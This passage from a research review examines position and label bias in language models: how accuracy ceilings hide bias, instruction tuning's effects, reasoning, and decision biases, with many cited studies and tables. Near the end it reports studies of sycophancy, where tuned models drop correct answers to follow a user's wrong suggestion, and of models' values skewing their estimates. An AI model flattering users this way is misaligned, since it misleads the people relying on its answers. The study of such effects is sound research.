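Even where the spread in accuracy falls with model size, position bias may not have weakened. Position affects accuracy only when it changes the chosen answer. A bias of a given strength can do that only on questions where the model gives its top answers nearly equal probability, and stronger models have fewer such questions.

For a model answering two-option questions, let L be the log-odds it would give the correct answer from content alone. Suppose L is normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 2, and being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's log-odds. The model then picks the correct answer when it is listed first if L is above −0.5, but when it is listed second only if L is above 0.5. Its choice therefore depends on position when L is between −0.5 and 0.5. That range covers 19.1% of questions for a weak model whose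 average L is 0.5, and 6.6% for a strong model whose average L is 3.

| Model | Accuracy, correct answer first | Accuracy, correct answer second | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, pull of 0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| Strong, pull of 0.5 | 96.0% | 89.4% | 6.6 |
| Strong, pull of 1.0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 |

The strong model looks less biased than the weak model even when its pull is twice as large. The two spreads would match only if the strong model's pull reached about 1.36, almost three times the weak model's.

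Accuracy also puts a strict limit on the spread, which Ok and colleagues derive in the paper that splits a bias score into a flip rate and a skew. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions four times each, so that every option appears once in every position, and gets 95% of its 400 answers right, leaving 20 wrong. If its choice changes on a question, at least one of its answers to that question is wrong, so its choice can change on at most 20 questions. For K options and accuracy A, the flip rate (the share of questions on which the choice changes) can't exceed K(1 − A). The spread can't exceed the flip rate, because a question that gets the same answer in every order is right in all of them or wrong in all of them. At 99% accuracy on four-option questions, the spread is therefore at most 4 points, however strongly the model favors a position.

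Ok and colleagues tested 41 models with public weights on 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. It was still −0.88 on four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where accuracy doesn't limit the flip rate, so that limit can't fully explain the correlation. Near-ties between options probably explain more of it. When they compared a question that flipped with one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. More accurate models changed far fewer answers, but the answers that did change leaned towards particular letters almost as much. The correlation between this skew and accuracy was only −0.33.

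Results from long lists of options are also consistent with this. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from as many as 160 candidates. As the list grew, they chose candidates near the front more often, although the correct answers were spread evenly, and this tendency was particularly strong in smaller models. A longer list probably creates more near-ties, and a weaker model has more of them to begin with. A longer list also lengthens the prompt, so some of the effect may come from later candidates having less influence on the model's output.

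Qwen3-235B is more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so by the ceiling argument it should have a smaller spread if both models had the same pull. Instead, its spread is almost twice as large. Sharpening wouldn't produce this either, because it leaves the top answer unchanged. Most likely, position became stronger relative to content, at least for direct answers. The ceiling argument also makes GPT-5.2's small English spread weak evidence that its pull is small.

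Position bias is even harder to detect in the newest models. Ok and colleagues gave 535 MMLU questions to three OpenAI models released after GPT-5.2, asking for a one-letter reply. They also repeated the questions with the options in the same order, because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. For gpt-6.1-sol, 1.7% of answers changed on repetition and 1.6% changed when the options moved. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for gpt-5.6-terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for gpt-6-luna, the only model for which the difference was statistically clear. Most of the apparent sensitivity to order is therefore randomness. A conservative statistical test found no preference for any position in the three models. This is good news for anyone running MMLU, but we can't infer from it how these models would behave on questions where they are nearly indifferent between the options.

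### Choices without a correct answer

Choices with no correct answer, such as the portfolios of Buchanan and Foster, avoid the ceiling, and on these the larger models did no better. When the two portfolios were identical, Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.27 for evenness, compared with 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored 0.01 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.00, meaning that they almost always gave the same letter. However, the score can change greatly with the prompt's layout. For Ministral 3 8B, it rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when a more compact layout replaced full sentences.

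Tests with identical portfolios also exaggerate the importance of a small position preference, because the options don't differ in value. Position had a stronger pull on the larger of two Qwen3 models but decided fewer of its choices. On randomly chosen pairs of portfolios, the average pull was −0.97 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.63 for the 14-billion one, a reversal in direction and an increase of about two thirds in size. But the effect of a portfolio's value on the log-odds almost doubled. In choices that traded return against risk, position decided 20% of comparisons for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. Between portfolios of about equal value, it decided 53% and 39%.

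A model that writes multiple-choice questions must also decide where to put the correct answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write questions about school subjects and BBC news articles, then counted how often the correct answer was in each position. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the four positions' shares by 0.25. The result is 0 for an even split, 0.45 for shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and 1.73 if every correct answer is in the same position.

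| Model | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, has the most even distribution. Qwen3-30B is less even than Qwen3-4B on both tasks, although the two are level on school subjects by a second measure. Tang and colleagues take these results as evidence that scaling doesn't necessarily reduce position bias. The results are reasonable evidence against a general rule, but the Qwen comparison is weaker than it looks because Qwen3-30B uses fewer parameters per token than Qwen3-4B.

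Writing a question is also a different task from answering one. The correct answer can go in any position, so knowing more about geography doesn't help a model choose between B and C. The bias exists only across a set of questions, and a model has to keep track of its earlier placements to avoid it. When Tang and colleagues added an instruction to balance the positions, the distributions became more even, and those of DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro became almost perfectly even on the news task. Larger and reasoning models generally responded best to the instruction, so much of their original bias may have arisen because they hadn't been told to balance the answers.

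The model also seems to begin choosing the answer's position before it writes the options. Using probes on the hidden states at the end of the question, Tang and colleagues predicted the coming answer's position better than chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a suitable vector to those states moved up to 22% of answers from A to B, while random vectors of the same length moved 8 to 10%. Some of the interventions also changed the question, so their effects weren't limited to position. The mechanism may differ when a model answers someone else's question, because the options are already in the prompt.

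### Images and prompt formats

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provide several comparisons within a model family. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, put the same questions in 48 formats, varying the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label and the separator between options. They also rotated the options to cancel out position, so their results concern sensitivity to format rather than position bias.

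On V*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% depending on the format, a spread of 9.1 points. The spread for the 32-billion-parameter version was 2.7 points. Gemma-3's spread instead grew with size, from 3.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 5.9 at 27 billion. GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini both had a spread of 4.2. A ceiling effect explains little of the drop between the Qwen models, because their average accuracy rose only from 77% to 81% while the spread fell by 70%. Average accuracy for the two Gemma-3 models was 34% and 45%, a range where better performance can expose more sensitivity to format because there are more correct answers to lose.

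Part of the problem comes from tokenization. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket and a letter into one token, so the separate token for "A" never appears in the prompt. In their main comparison of seven models, Rosenthal and colleagues found that this lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by an average of 43 points and LLaVA-OV's by 31, but did not affect Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate. Merging can make the letter harder for the model to use. This is a different problem from favouring A, and there is no particular reason to expect extra parameters to fix it.

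An earlier study, *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), varied the wording instead, testing 61 prompts on ten models, including three sizes of InternVL2.5. On one benchmark, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 50.0% with the simplest prompt and averaged 43.6% with the others after the extremes were trimmed. This 6.4-point gap shrank to 0.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.3 at 38 billion. Yet GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive to wording than the open models. The prompts included an instruction to act as a careless student and a statement that option A had a 25% chance of being correct. A model that follows instructions well should react to some of these prompts, so its sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault.

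Option order could also distort comparisons between model sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) documents visual tasks on which a smaller model beats a larger one, and retests six of them with the options rearranged. The smaller model still won in all 11 rearrangements, though by varying margins, so position bias in the larger model can't be the main reason it lost.

### Reasoning before answering

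In Li and colleagues' MMLU results, reasoning reduced position bias more consistently than model size did. Without examples in the prompt, the average spread of the eight models fell from 8.0 points for direct answers to 3.5 with the instruction "Let's think step by step". Qwen3-235B's spread fell from 12.1 to 2.7, but GPT-5.2's didn't change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. Li and colleagues also tested the two DeepSeek models in "thinking" mode, in which a model produces a long chain of reasoning by default. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions, and DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. That may be right, but two models from one developer are limited evidence for it.

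Reasoning could help by making the model's credence more stable or by replacing its first impression with a calculation. In the Gandhi example, a model that answers directly picks a letter from the list in one step, and the position of 78 can influence that step. A model that reasons can write that Gandhi was born in October 1869 and died in January 1948, calculate that he was 78, and then find that option. The order of the options has little to do with the subtraction, but it may still affect which facts the model writes down first or the final step from 78 to a letter.

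The results for Qwen3-235B favour calculation as the explanation. The same parameters produced both spreads, so reasoning did not remove whatever made the model's direct answers depend on position. It is fair to argue that the credence that matters is the one a model has after thinking, as we would say of a person who checks a sum. But that credence is only as steady as the reasoning behind it, and it can't be used to judge the answers the model gives without reasoning.

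If reasoning reduces position bias by helping models calculate, it should help less when there is nothing to calculate. When Buchanan and Foster let four models write an explanation before choosing a portfolio, position bias increased in all four.

| Model | Pull without reasoning | Pull with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
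| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 |

The portfolios' value also had more effect on the log-odds after reasoning, but the pull of position grew by a larger factor in all four models, so sharpening alone doesn't explain the increase. A plausible explanation is that the written argument commits the model to one option. If position decides which option the argument favors at the start, the model will then choose that option's letter with great confidence. All four models are small, and a larger model's argument might depend less on position.

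Reasoning can also reduce a position preference when models write questions, where there is no fact to calculate, but not reliably. Tang and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-30B more even on both school subjects and news articles. DeepSeek-Reasoner was slightly more even than DeepSeek-Chat on school subjects but much less even on news articles, at 1.03 against DeepSeek-Chat's 0.77.

The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether it helped. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies a different bias, in which a model's own values shift its numerical estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions. But models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured. Because the first estimate affected how long the models reasoned, the correlation can't show that the extra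 reasoning removed the bias.

A better test would let a model reason about a list of options, then shuffle the list before the model gives a letter. If the model has worked out an answer such as 78, it should choose the letter that now labels 78. But if it has mainly argued for the first option, it may still choose that option's content after the shuffle. The experiment therefore also needs a second run in which the model reasons about the options in a different order. An answer is independent of the initial order only if it stays the same both after the shuffle and in the second run.

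## What instruction tuning does to label bias and decision biases

Reif and Schwartz compared label bias in the base and tuned versions of five models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. All ten versions completed 279 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. Every task had a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", "positive" and "negative", or A to D. The prompts contained zero to 16 demonstrations, which are example questions with their correct answers.

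### Two measures of label bias

A preference for one label can affect which questions a model gets right. Reif and Schwartz measure this with the relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across labels:

RSD = (1/a) √[(1/K) Σ (aᵢ − a)²]

K is the number of labels, aᵢ is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is label i, and a is the overall accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on 100 questions and "no" on another 100, and a model gets 90 of the first group right and 50 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 0.70, each group's accuracy differs from that by 0.20, and the RSD is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. A model that always answers "yes" would have an RSD of 1.

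Their other measure, BiasScore, is the total variation distance between the model's average probabilities and an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/K|

Here p̄(y) is the average probability of label y. Reif and Schwartz average the probabilities within each group of questions that share a correct answer, then across the groups, so an uneven mix of correct answers in the test doesn't count as bias. If the model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.80 when "yes" is correct and 0.46 when "no" is correct, p̄ is 0.63 for "yes" and the BiasScore is 0.13.

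BiasScore and RSD can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but it always answers "yes", so its RSD is 1. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when "yes" is correct and 0.45 when it isn't has a BiasScore of 0.20, but it answers every question correctly, so its RSD is 0.

### More even accuracy, less even probabilities

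The scores below are for three of the pairs with eight demonstrations, averaged over five sets of demonstrations. F1 measures performance, counting both missed and wrongly given labels.

| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2 13B, tuned | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.134 |
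| Mistral 7B, base | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.085 |

Tuning lowers RSD and raises BiasScore in all three pairs. Reif and Schwartz report similar trends for Falcon. They also find that RSD improves with size while BiasScore doesn't, but these figures only weakly support the finding about BiasScore. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, BiasScore rises slightly in the base models and falls slightly in the tuned ones.

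They interpret this to mean that tuned models predict some labels more confidently than others. We can be more specific by applying the three explanations for a smaller bias to an example. Suppose a test has five questions whose answer is "yes" and five whose answer is "no". In each group, the content favours the correct answer by log-odds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the model has a pull of 0.35 towards "yes". The model gets all five "yes" questions right but only two of the "no" questions. The table shows what happens if tuning adds 0.12 to the content term on every question, cuts the pull to 0.25, or multiplies all log-odds by four.

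| | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| More evidence | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Weaker pull | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Sharpening | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| More evidence and sharpening | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Weaker pull and sharpening | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Sharpening alone can't lower the RSD, because it never changes the top answer. In this example, neither more evidence nor a weaker pull raises the BiasScore. Only sharpening combined with one of these two changes reproduces what Reif and Schwartz found. Their results therefore suggest that tuning sharpened the probabilities and also either added evidence or weakened the pull, but we can't tell which from the two scores.

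Their comparison of the best- and worst-performing demonstration sets for each task also points to sharpening. In the base Llama-2 7B, RSD was 0.38 with the best sets and 1.08 with the worst, while BiasScore barely changed (0.068 and 0.071). In the tuned version, both were higher with the worst sets: RSD rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and BiasScore from 0.095 to 0.197. When probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a label's average probability is close to the share of questions on which the model chooses it, so lopsided answers raise the BiasScore. A base model with hedged probabilities can give equally lopsided answers without a high BiasScore.

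Extreme probabilities also make BiasScore noisier, and noise can only push it up from zero. Reif and Schwartz computed it from 32 questions per task. At that sample size, a model with no label preference that is right 70% of the time on a balanced two-label task would have an average BiasScore of about 0.01 by chance alone if it gave each chosen answer a probability of 0.6. The average would be about 0.06 if it gave each chosen answer a probability of 1. Part of the rise from 0.077 to 0.141 in Llama-2 7B may therefore come from more extreme probabilities amplifying noise, rather than from a stronger preference for any label.

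In 18 of the tasks, the labels were interchangeable, mostly letters or numbers for multiple-choice options. Models were usually less biased on these tasks than on the full set, but tuned models given eight or more demonstrations were often more biased on them. On two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless at least seven demonstrations had the same label. The tuned models were less sensitive to this imbalance.

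The contamination that Reif and Schwartz warn about could account for some of Llama-2's improvement, because its tuning data included the Flan collection, about 20% of which comes from Super-NaturalInstructions. The warning doesn't extend to Mistral, which changes in the same direction but by less.

### Newer models

Llama-2, Mistral 7B and Falcon all date from 2023. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from three later families, Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1, on questions with two, three or four possible answers. They measured how far each model's label choices were from an even split. Larger models and tuned models usually chose labels more evenly. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B reduced the distance from an even split on all ten datasets, and the average fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Because this measure ignores probabilities, the results support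 Reif and Schwartz's finding about RSD but don't retest their finding about BiasScore.

The improvement was uneven. On two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, the base Llama 3.1 8B used only two of the three labels. Instruction tuning reduced the distance from 0.33 to 0.22 on one dataset but only to 0.31 on the other.

Bhatt and Ivanova also developed a correction that helps distinguish whether tuning weakened the pull toward a label or added evidence. They estimate a model's average log-probability for each label on 100 questions with balanced answers, then subtract it from that label's score on the remaining questions. This removes any constant pull without changing the content term. After both models are corrected, the tuned model should stay ahead if tuning mainly added evidence, but the base model should catch up if tuning mainly weakened the pull.

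| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | Base | Tuned | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes/no | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | 59.0 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| Properties of things, yes/no | 79.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| Everyday situations, yes/no | 65.9 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| MMLU humanities, A–D | 52.5 | 57.6 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| MMLU science and technology, A–D | 52.1 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

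After the correction, the tuned model's average lead on the four yes/no datasets shrinks from 12 points to 0.3. Most of its gain there came from a better balance between "yes" and "no", and the base model already had the information it needed. On MMLU, including two groups of subjects not shown here, the tuned model leads by about four points with or without the correction, so a constant label preference doesn't explain its advantage. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is the clearest sign so far that tuning can weaken a bias relative to the influence of content without adding knowledge.

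A model's bias can vary with the prompt format and the dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova estimated a correction on one model or prompt format and applied it to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. Corrections transferred between datasets kept that much in 22% of cases.

Other recent comparisons show less improvement. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) labelled answer options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Tuning raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons, but narrowed the gap between the best and worst label style in only five. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge 327 research proposals already assessed by experts. Both versions were about equally biased towards calling proposals sound. The base model recognised 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19.0% of the unsound ones, compared with 92.8% and 19.2%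 for the tuned model. When told to judge more harshly, both became biased towards calling proposals unsound, the base model slightly more so. It recognised 98.7% of the unsound proposals but only 3.4% of the sound ones, compared with 89.3% and 17.2% for the tuned model.

The closest modern parallel to the BiasScore result comes from tasks where the correct probabilities are known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to sample from stated distributions and measured the total variation distance between the target and the samples. In all three pairs of base and tuned models, the distance was greater after tuning, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Further pretraining of the same Qwen base model on trillions of tokens, without instruction tuning, did not increase the distance. Sharpening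 would have this effect, as in the urn example. Mistral's developers describe tuning Mistral 7B with supervised learning and no RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect, although it may add to the overconfidence of other models.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Scores such as BiasScore depend on the probabilities a model gives to labels at the start of its reply. For a tuned model, these probabilities may have little to do with its answer. If the reply begins with "Sure", the letters A to D share the remaining probability, and the most probable letter may differ from the one the model later chooses.

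Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the written answer in six tuned models. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2 7B, 35.3% for the 13B version and 13.2% for the 70B version. The rate was between 9% and 15% for three Mistral models. Some mismatches were refusals. Llama-2 7B declined every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token probabilities still produced an answer.

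First-token probabilities can also show a label bias that the written answers mostly lack. When a survey prompt included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", Llama-2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a prompt without the example. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, shuffled the contents of the options and measured the entropy of each model's answers across the shuffles, which is zero if the answer never changes. The tuned Llama-2 7B scored 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones, and Gemma 7B scored 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B, which usually starts its reply with a letter, scored 0.52 for both. The written answers still depended on the order of the options, but first-token probabilities exaggerated that dependence in the models that didn't reply with a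 bare letter.

This could have inflated the BiasScores of Reif and Schwartz's tuned models. The rise was largest in the Llama-2 pairs, where mismatches are common, and smallest in the Mistral pair, where they are rare. But Reif and Schwartz's eight demonstrations show the model exactly how to answer, which probably makes mismatches less frequent than in tests without examples. Three pairs are also too few to establish a pattern.

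A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so scoring the written answers of both models would not fix the comparison. Researchers can either use the same method for both models, even though it suits one of them badly, or use different methods and accept that part of the difference may come from the measurement. Demonstrations help because both models can follow them, but they may introduce their own label bias.

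### Survey questions

Survey questions about opinions or personal circumstances, like the choices between portfolios, have no correct answer, so higher accuracy can't hide a bias.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, compared Llama-2's base and chat models on opinion questions, sampling 50 answers to each version of a question. They reversed the order of the options, asked whether something should be forbidden rather than whether it should be allowed, and added or removed a middle option. The table gives the average change in percentage points. Positive numbers are changes in the direction found in human surveys.

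| Change to the question | Base 7B, 13B, 70B | Chat 7B, 13B, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 24.9, 45.8, 5.1 | −9.8, −9.3, −0.5 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −60.4, −55.1, −42.2 | −7.1, −7.3, 4.0 |
| Middle option added or removed | 1.1, −3.5, 12.2 | 20.1, 21.3, 26.5 |

The chat models are less sensitive to order at every size. The "forbid" result probably reflects label bias too. Its score is the percentage of "no" answers to the "allow" question minus the percentage of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question. "Yes" was always option A, so a model that chose A 80% of the time regardless of the question would score −60, almost exactly the base 7B model's score. The chat models score near zero, which suggests that they split their answers much more evenly between "yes" and "no".

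Tuning made the models more sensitive to the middle option, which changes the available choices, and to misspelled words, which don't. Where typos had a significant effect in both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average. A possible explanation is that tuning taught the models to disregard the order of the options but respond more strongly to everything else, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

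Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a substantial preference for the letter A in all 43 models they tested, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. They gave the models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. For each question, they averaged the probability of the letter A over the possible orders of the answers and subtracted the probability an unbiased model would give it.

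After the averaging, base models' answers were almost uniform on every question, so the content had contributed next to nothing. Tuned models still leaned towards particular answers on some questions but not others. Two models with the same average preference for A can therefore have different pulls towards it. For example, a base model with no content term that gives A a probability of 0.70 on every two-option question has a pull of 0.85 in log-odds. A tuned model with a content term of 2 in favour of one answer needs a pull of about 1.7 to give A the same average probability over both orders. On this reading, tuning increased both the pull and the content term, as sharpening would.

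The two survey studies are hard to reconcile on label bias. They used different questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over answer orders, which Tjuatja and colleagues did not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also covered many more models, including older ones tuned by different developers. The improvement Tjuatja and colleagues found may be specific to the way Meta tuned Llama-2.

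### Whether tuning creates biases or exposes them

The preference for A seems to begin in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because it often begins an English sentence. They replaced the label B with I, another common first word, and shuffled both the letters and the order. Small base models then preferred I to A. When the labels were less distinctive letters, such as R, S and N, label bias became somewhat less common, but the preference for certain positions grew. This bias, at least, plausibly comes from ordinary text, and tuning can only strengthen or weaken it.

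The evidence on origins is more extensive for decision biases, in which a model's choice departs from a standard of rational choice or valid reasoning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three that psychologists had found in people:

- **Decoy effect.** A model chooses between a cheap phone and a better, dearer one. A third phone then joins the list that is clearly worse than one of them, the target, but not the other. The addition shouldn't matter, but it makes people more likely to choose the target.
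- **Certainty effect.** One option offers a 20% chance of $4,000 and the other a 25% chance of $3,000. Multiplying both chances by four gives an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. Many people switch from the larger prize to the certain one.
- **Belief bias.** A model judges whether a conclusion follows from two premises. An invalid argument about invented things is easier to reject than one with the same form whose conclusion is that some diamonds are transparent.

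For the decoy and certainty effects, the bias score is the share of prompts on which the model picks the target option when the biasing element is present, minus the share when it is absent. The belief bias scores similarly compare arguments about real things with arguments about invented things, with separate scores for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
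|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned model, listed second in each pair, usually has the higher score. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in more than its tuning, but this concern doesn't apply to the other two pairs.

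However, a low score doesn't show that a base model reasons well. GPT-3 almost always chose the last phone in the list. The study used every possible order, so a model that always chose the last phone would pick the target in half of the two-phone prompts and a third of the three-phone prompts, giving a score of −0.17. GPT-3 got that score with the cheaper target and nearly the same score with the more expensive one. Its position bias prevented a decoy effect. A model can misjudge prices and probabilities only if it responds to them, so a decision bias may appear simply because tuning has made the model respond to the content.

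One result for Mistral supports this. Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to show the model the format. The base model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's without examples. But the other base models' scores stayed low with examples, so unfamiliarity with the format can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also measured the two types of model differently, reading the tuned models' written answers but using the base models' probabilities, corrected for the answers each model favoured after the bare word "Answer:".

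Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data. In a method they call cross-tuning, they tuned each of two base models (OLMo-7B and T5-11B) on each of two instruction datasets (Tulu-2 and Flan), and repeated every combination with three random seeds. They then measured 32 biases in the resulting 12 models to see whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base model, as expected if the biases come from pretraining, or when they shared instruction data, as expected if the biases come from that data.

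They chose OLMo and T5 because tuning had moved some of their scores in opposite directions.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

A score of −0.32 is a large effect in the opposite direction to the human bias, so OLMo's negative scores don't mean that tuning made it more rational. Tuning made both models more sensitive to the manipulations, and the base model seems to have influenced the direction of the effect.

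The cross-tuned models were more alike when they shared a base model. Bias scores were on average 12% further apart between models with different bases than between models with the same base. They were only 4% further apart between models tuned on different instruction data than between models tuned on the same data. Grouping the models by base also fitted the scores about as well as a grouping that an algorithm found without knowing how the models were made. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

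Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their results suggest that it matters more than instruction data, but "main source" is a strong term for a 12% difference. Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of only 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly groups separate. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of pretraining data. The researchers tuned their models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it may preserve more of the base model than full tuning. The models from other developers had full tuning, which reduces this concern.

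Most of the 32 biases are decision biases, such as a preference for a guaranteed payment, which depend on the content of the options. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about label bias, such as a preference for the option labeled A regardless of its content. Anchoring is among the 32, but the similarity of models across all the biases together is weak evidence about anchoring alone.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions and attributed much more of the bias to tuning. Their seven cues included a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, irrelevant facts, wrongly labelled examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the letter the cue favoured when it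 was present.

| Model | Flips, base | Flips, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, and a model can flip only on questions it first gets right. A base model that mostly gives the same letter regardless of the question will have few correct answers that can flip, so a strong label bias could be mistaken for resistance to cues. GPT-3's decoy scores have the same problem.

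Gupta and colleagues therefore also trained probes to predict from a base model's hidden states which questions would flip in its tuned version, then repeated this without the cue to account for some questions being harder. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.17 for a user's suggestion and averaged 0.03 for five other cues. The hidden states of base models thus appear to reflect a user's suggestion to some extent before tuning, but there is little sign that they reflect the other cues. Gupta and colleagues compare these gains with scores 0.20 to 0.31 above chance in the tuned models, which exaggerates the difference because the tuned models' scores don't subtract the effect of question difficulty.

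Qwen's base model followed the cues even more often than the tuned version. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason. If so, learning from assistant-like text may matter more than when in training it happens. Researchers could test this directly with the saved versions of Olmo 3, whose midtraining included instruction data.

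## Anchoring before and after post-training

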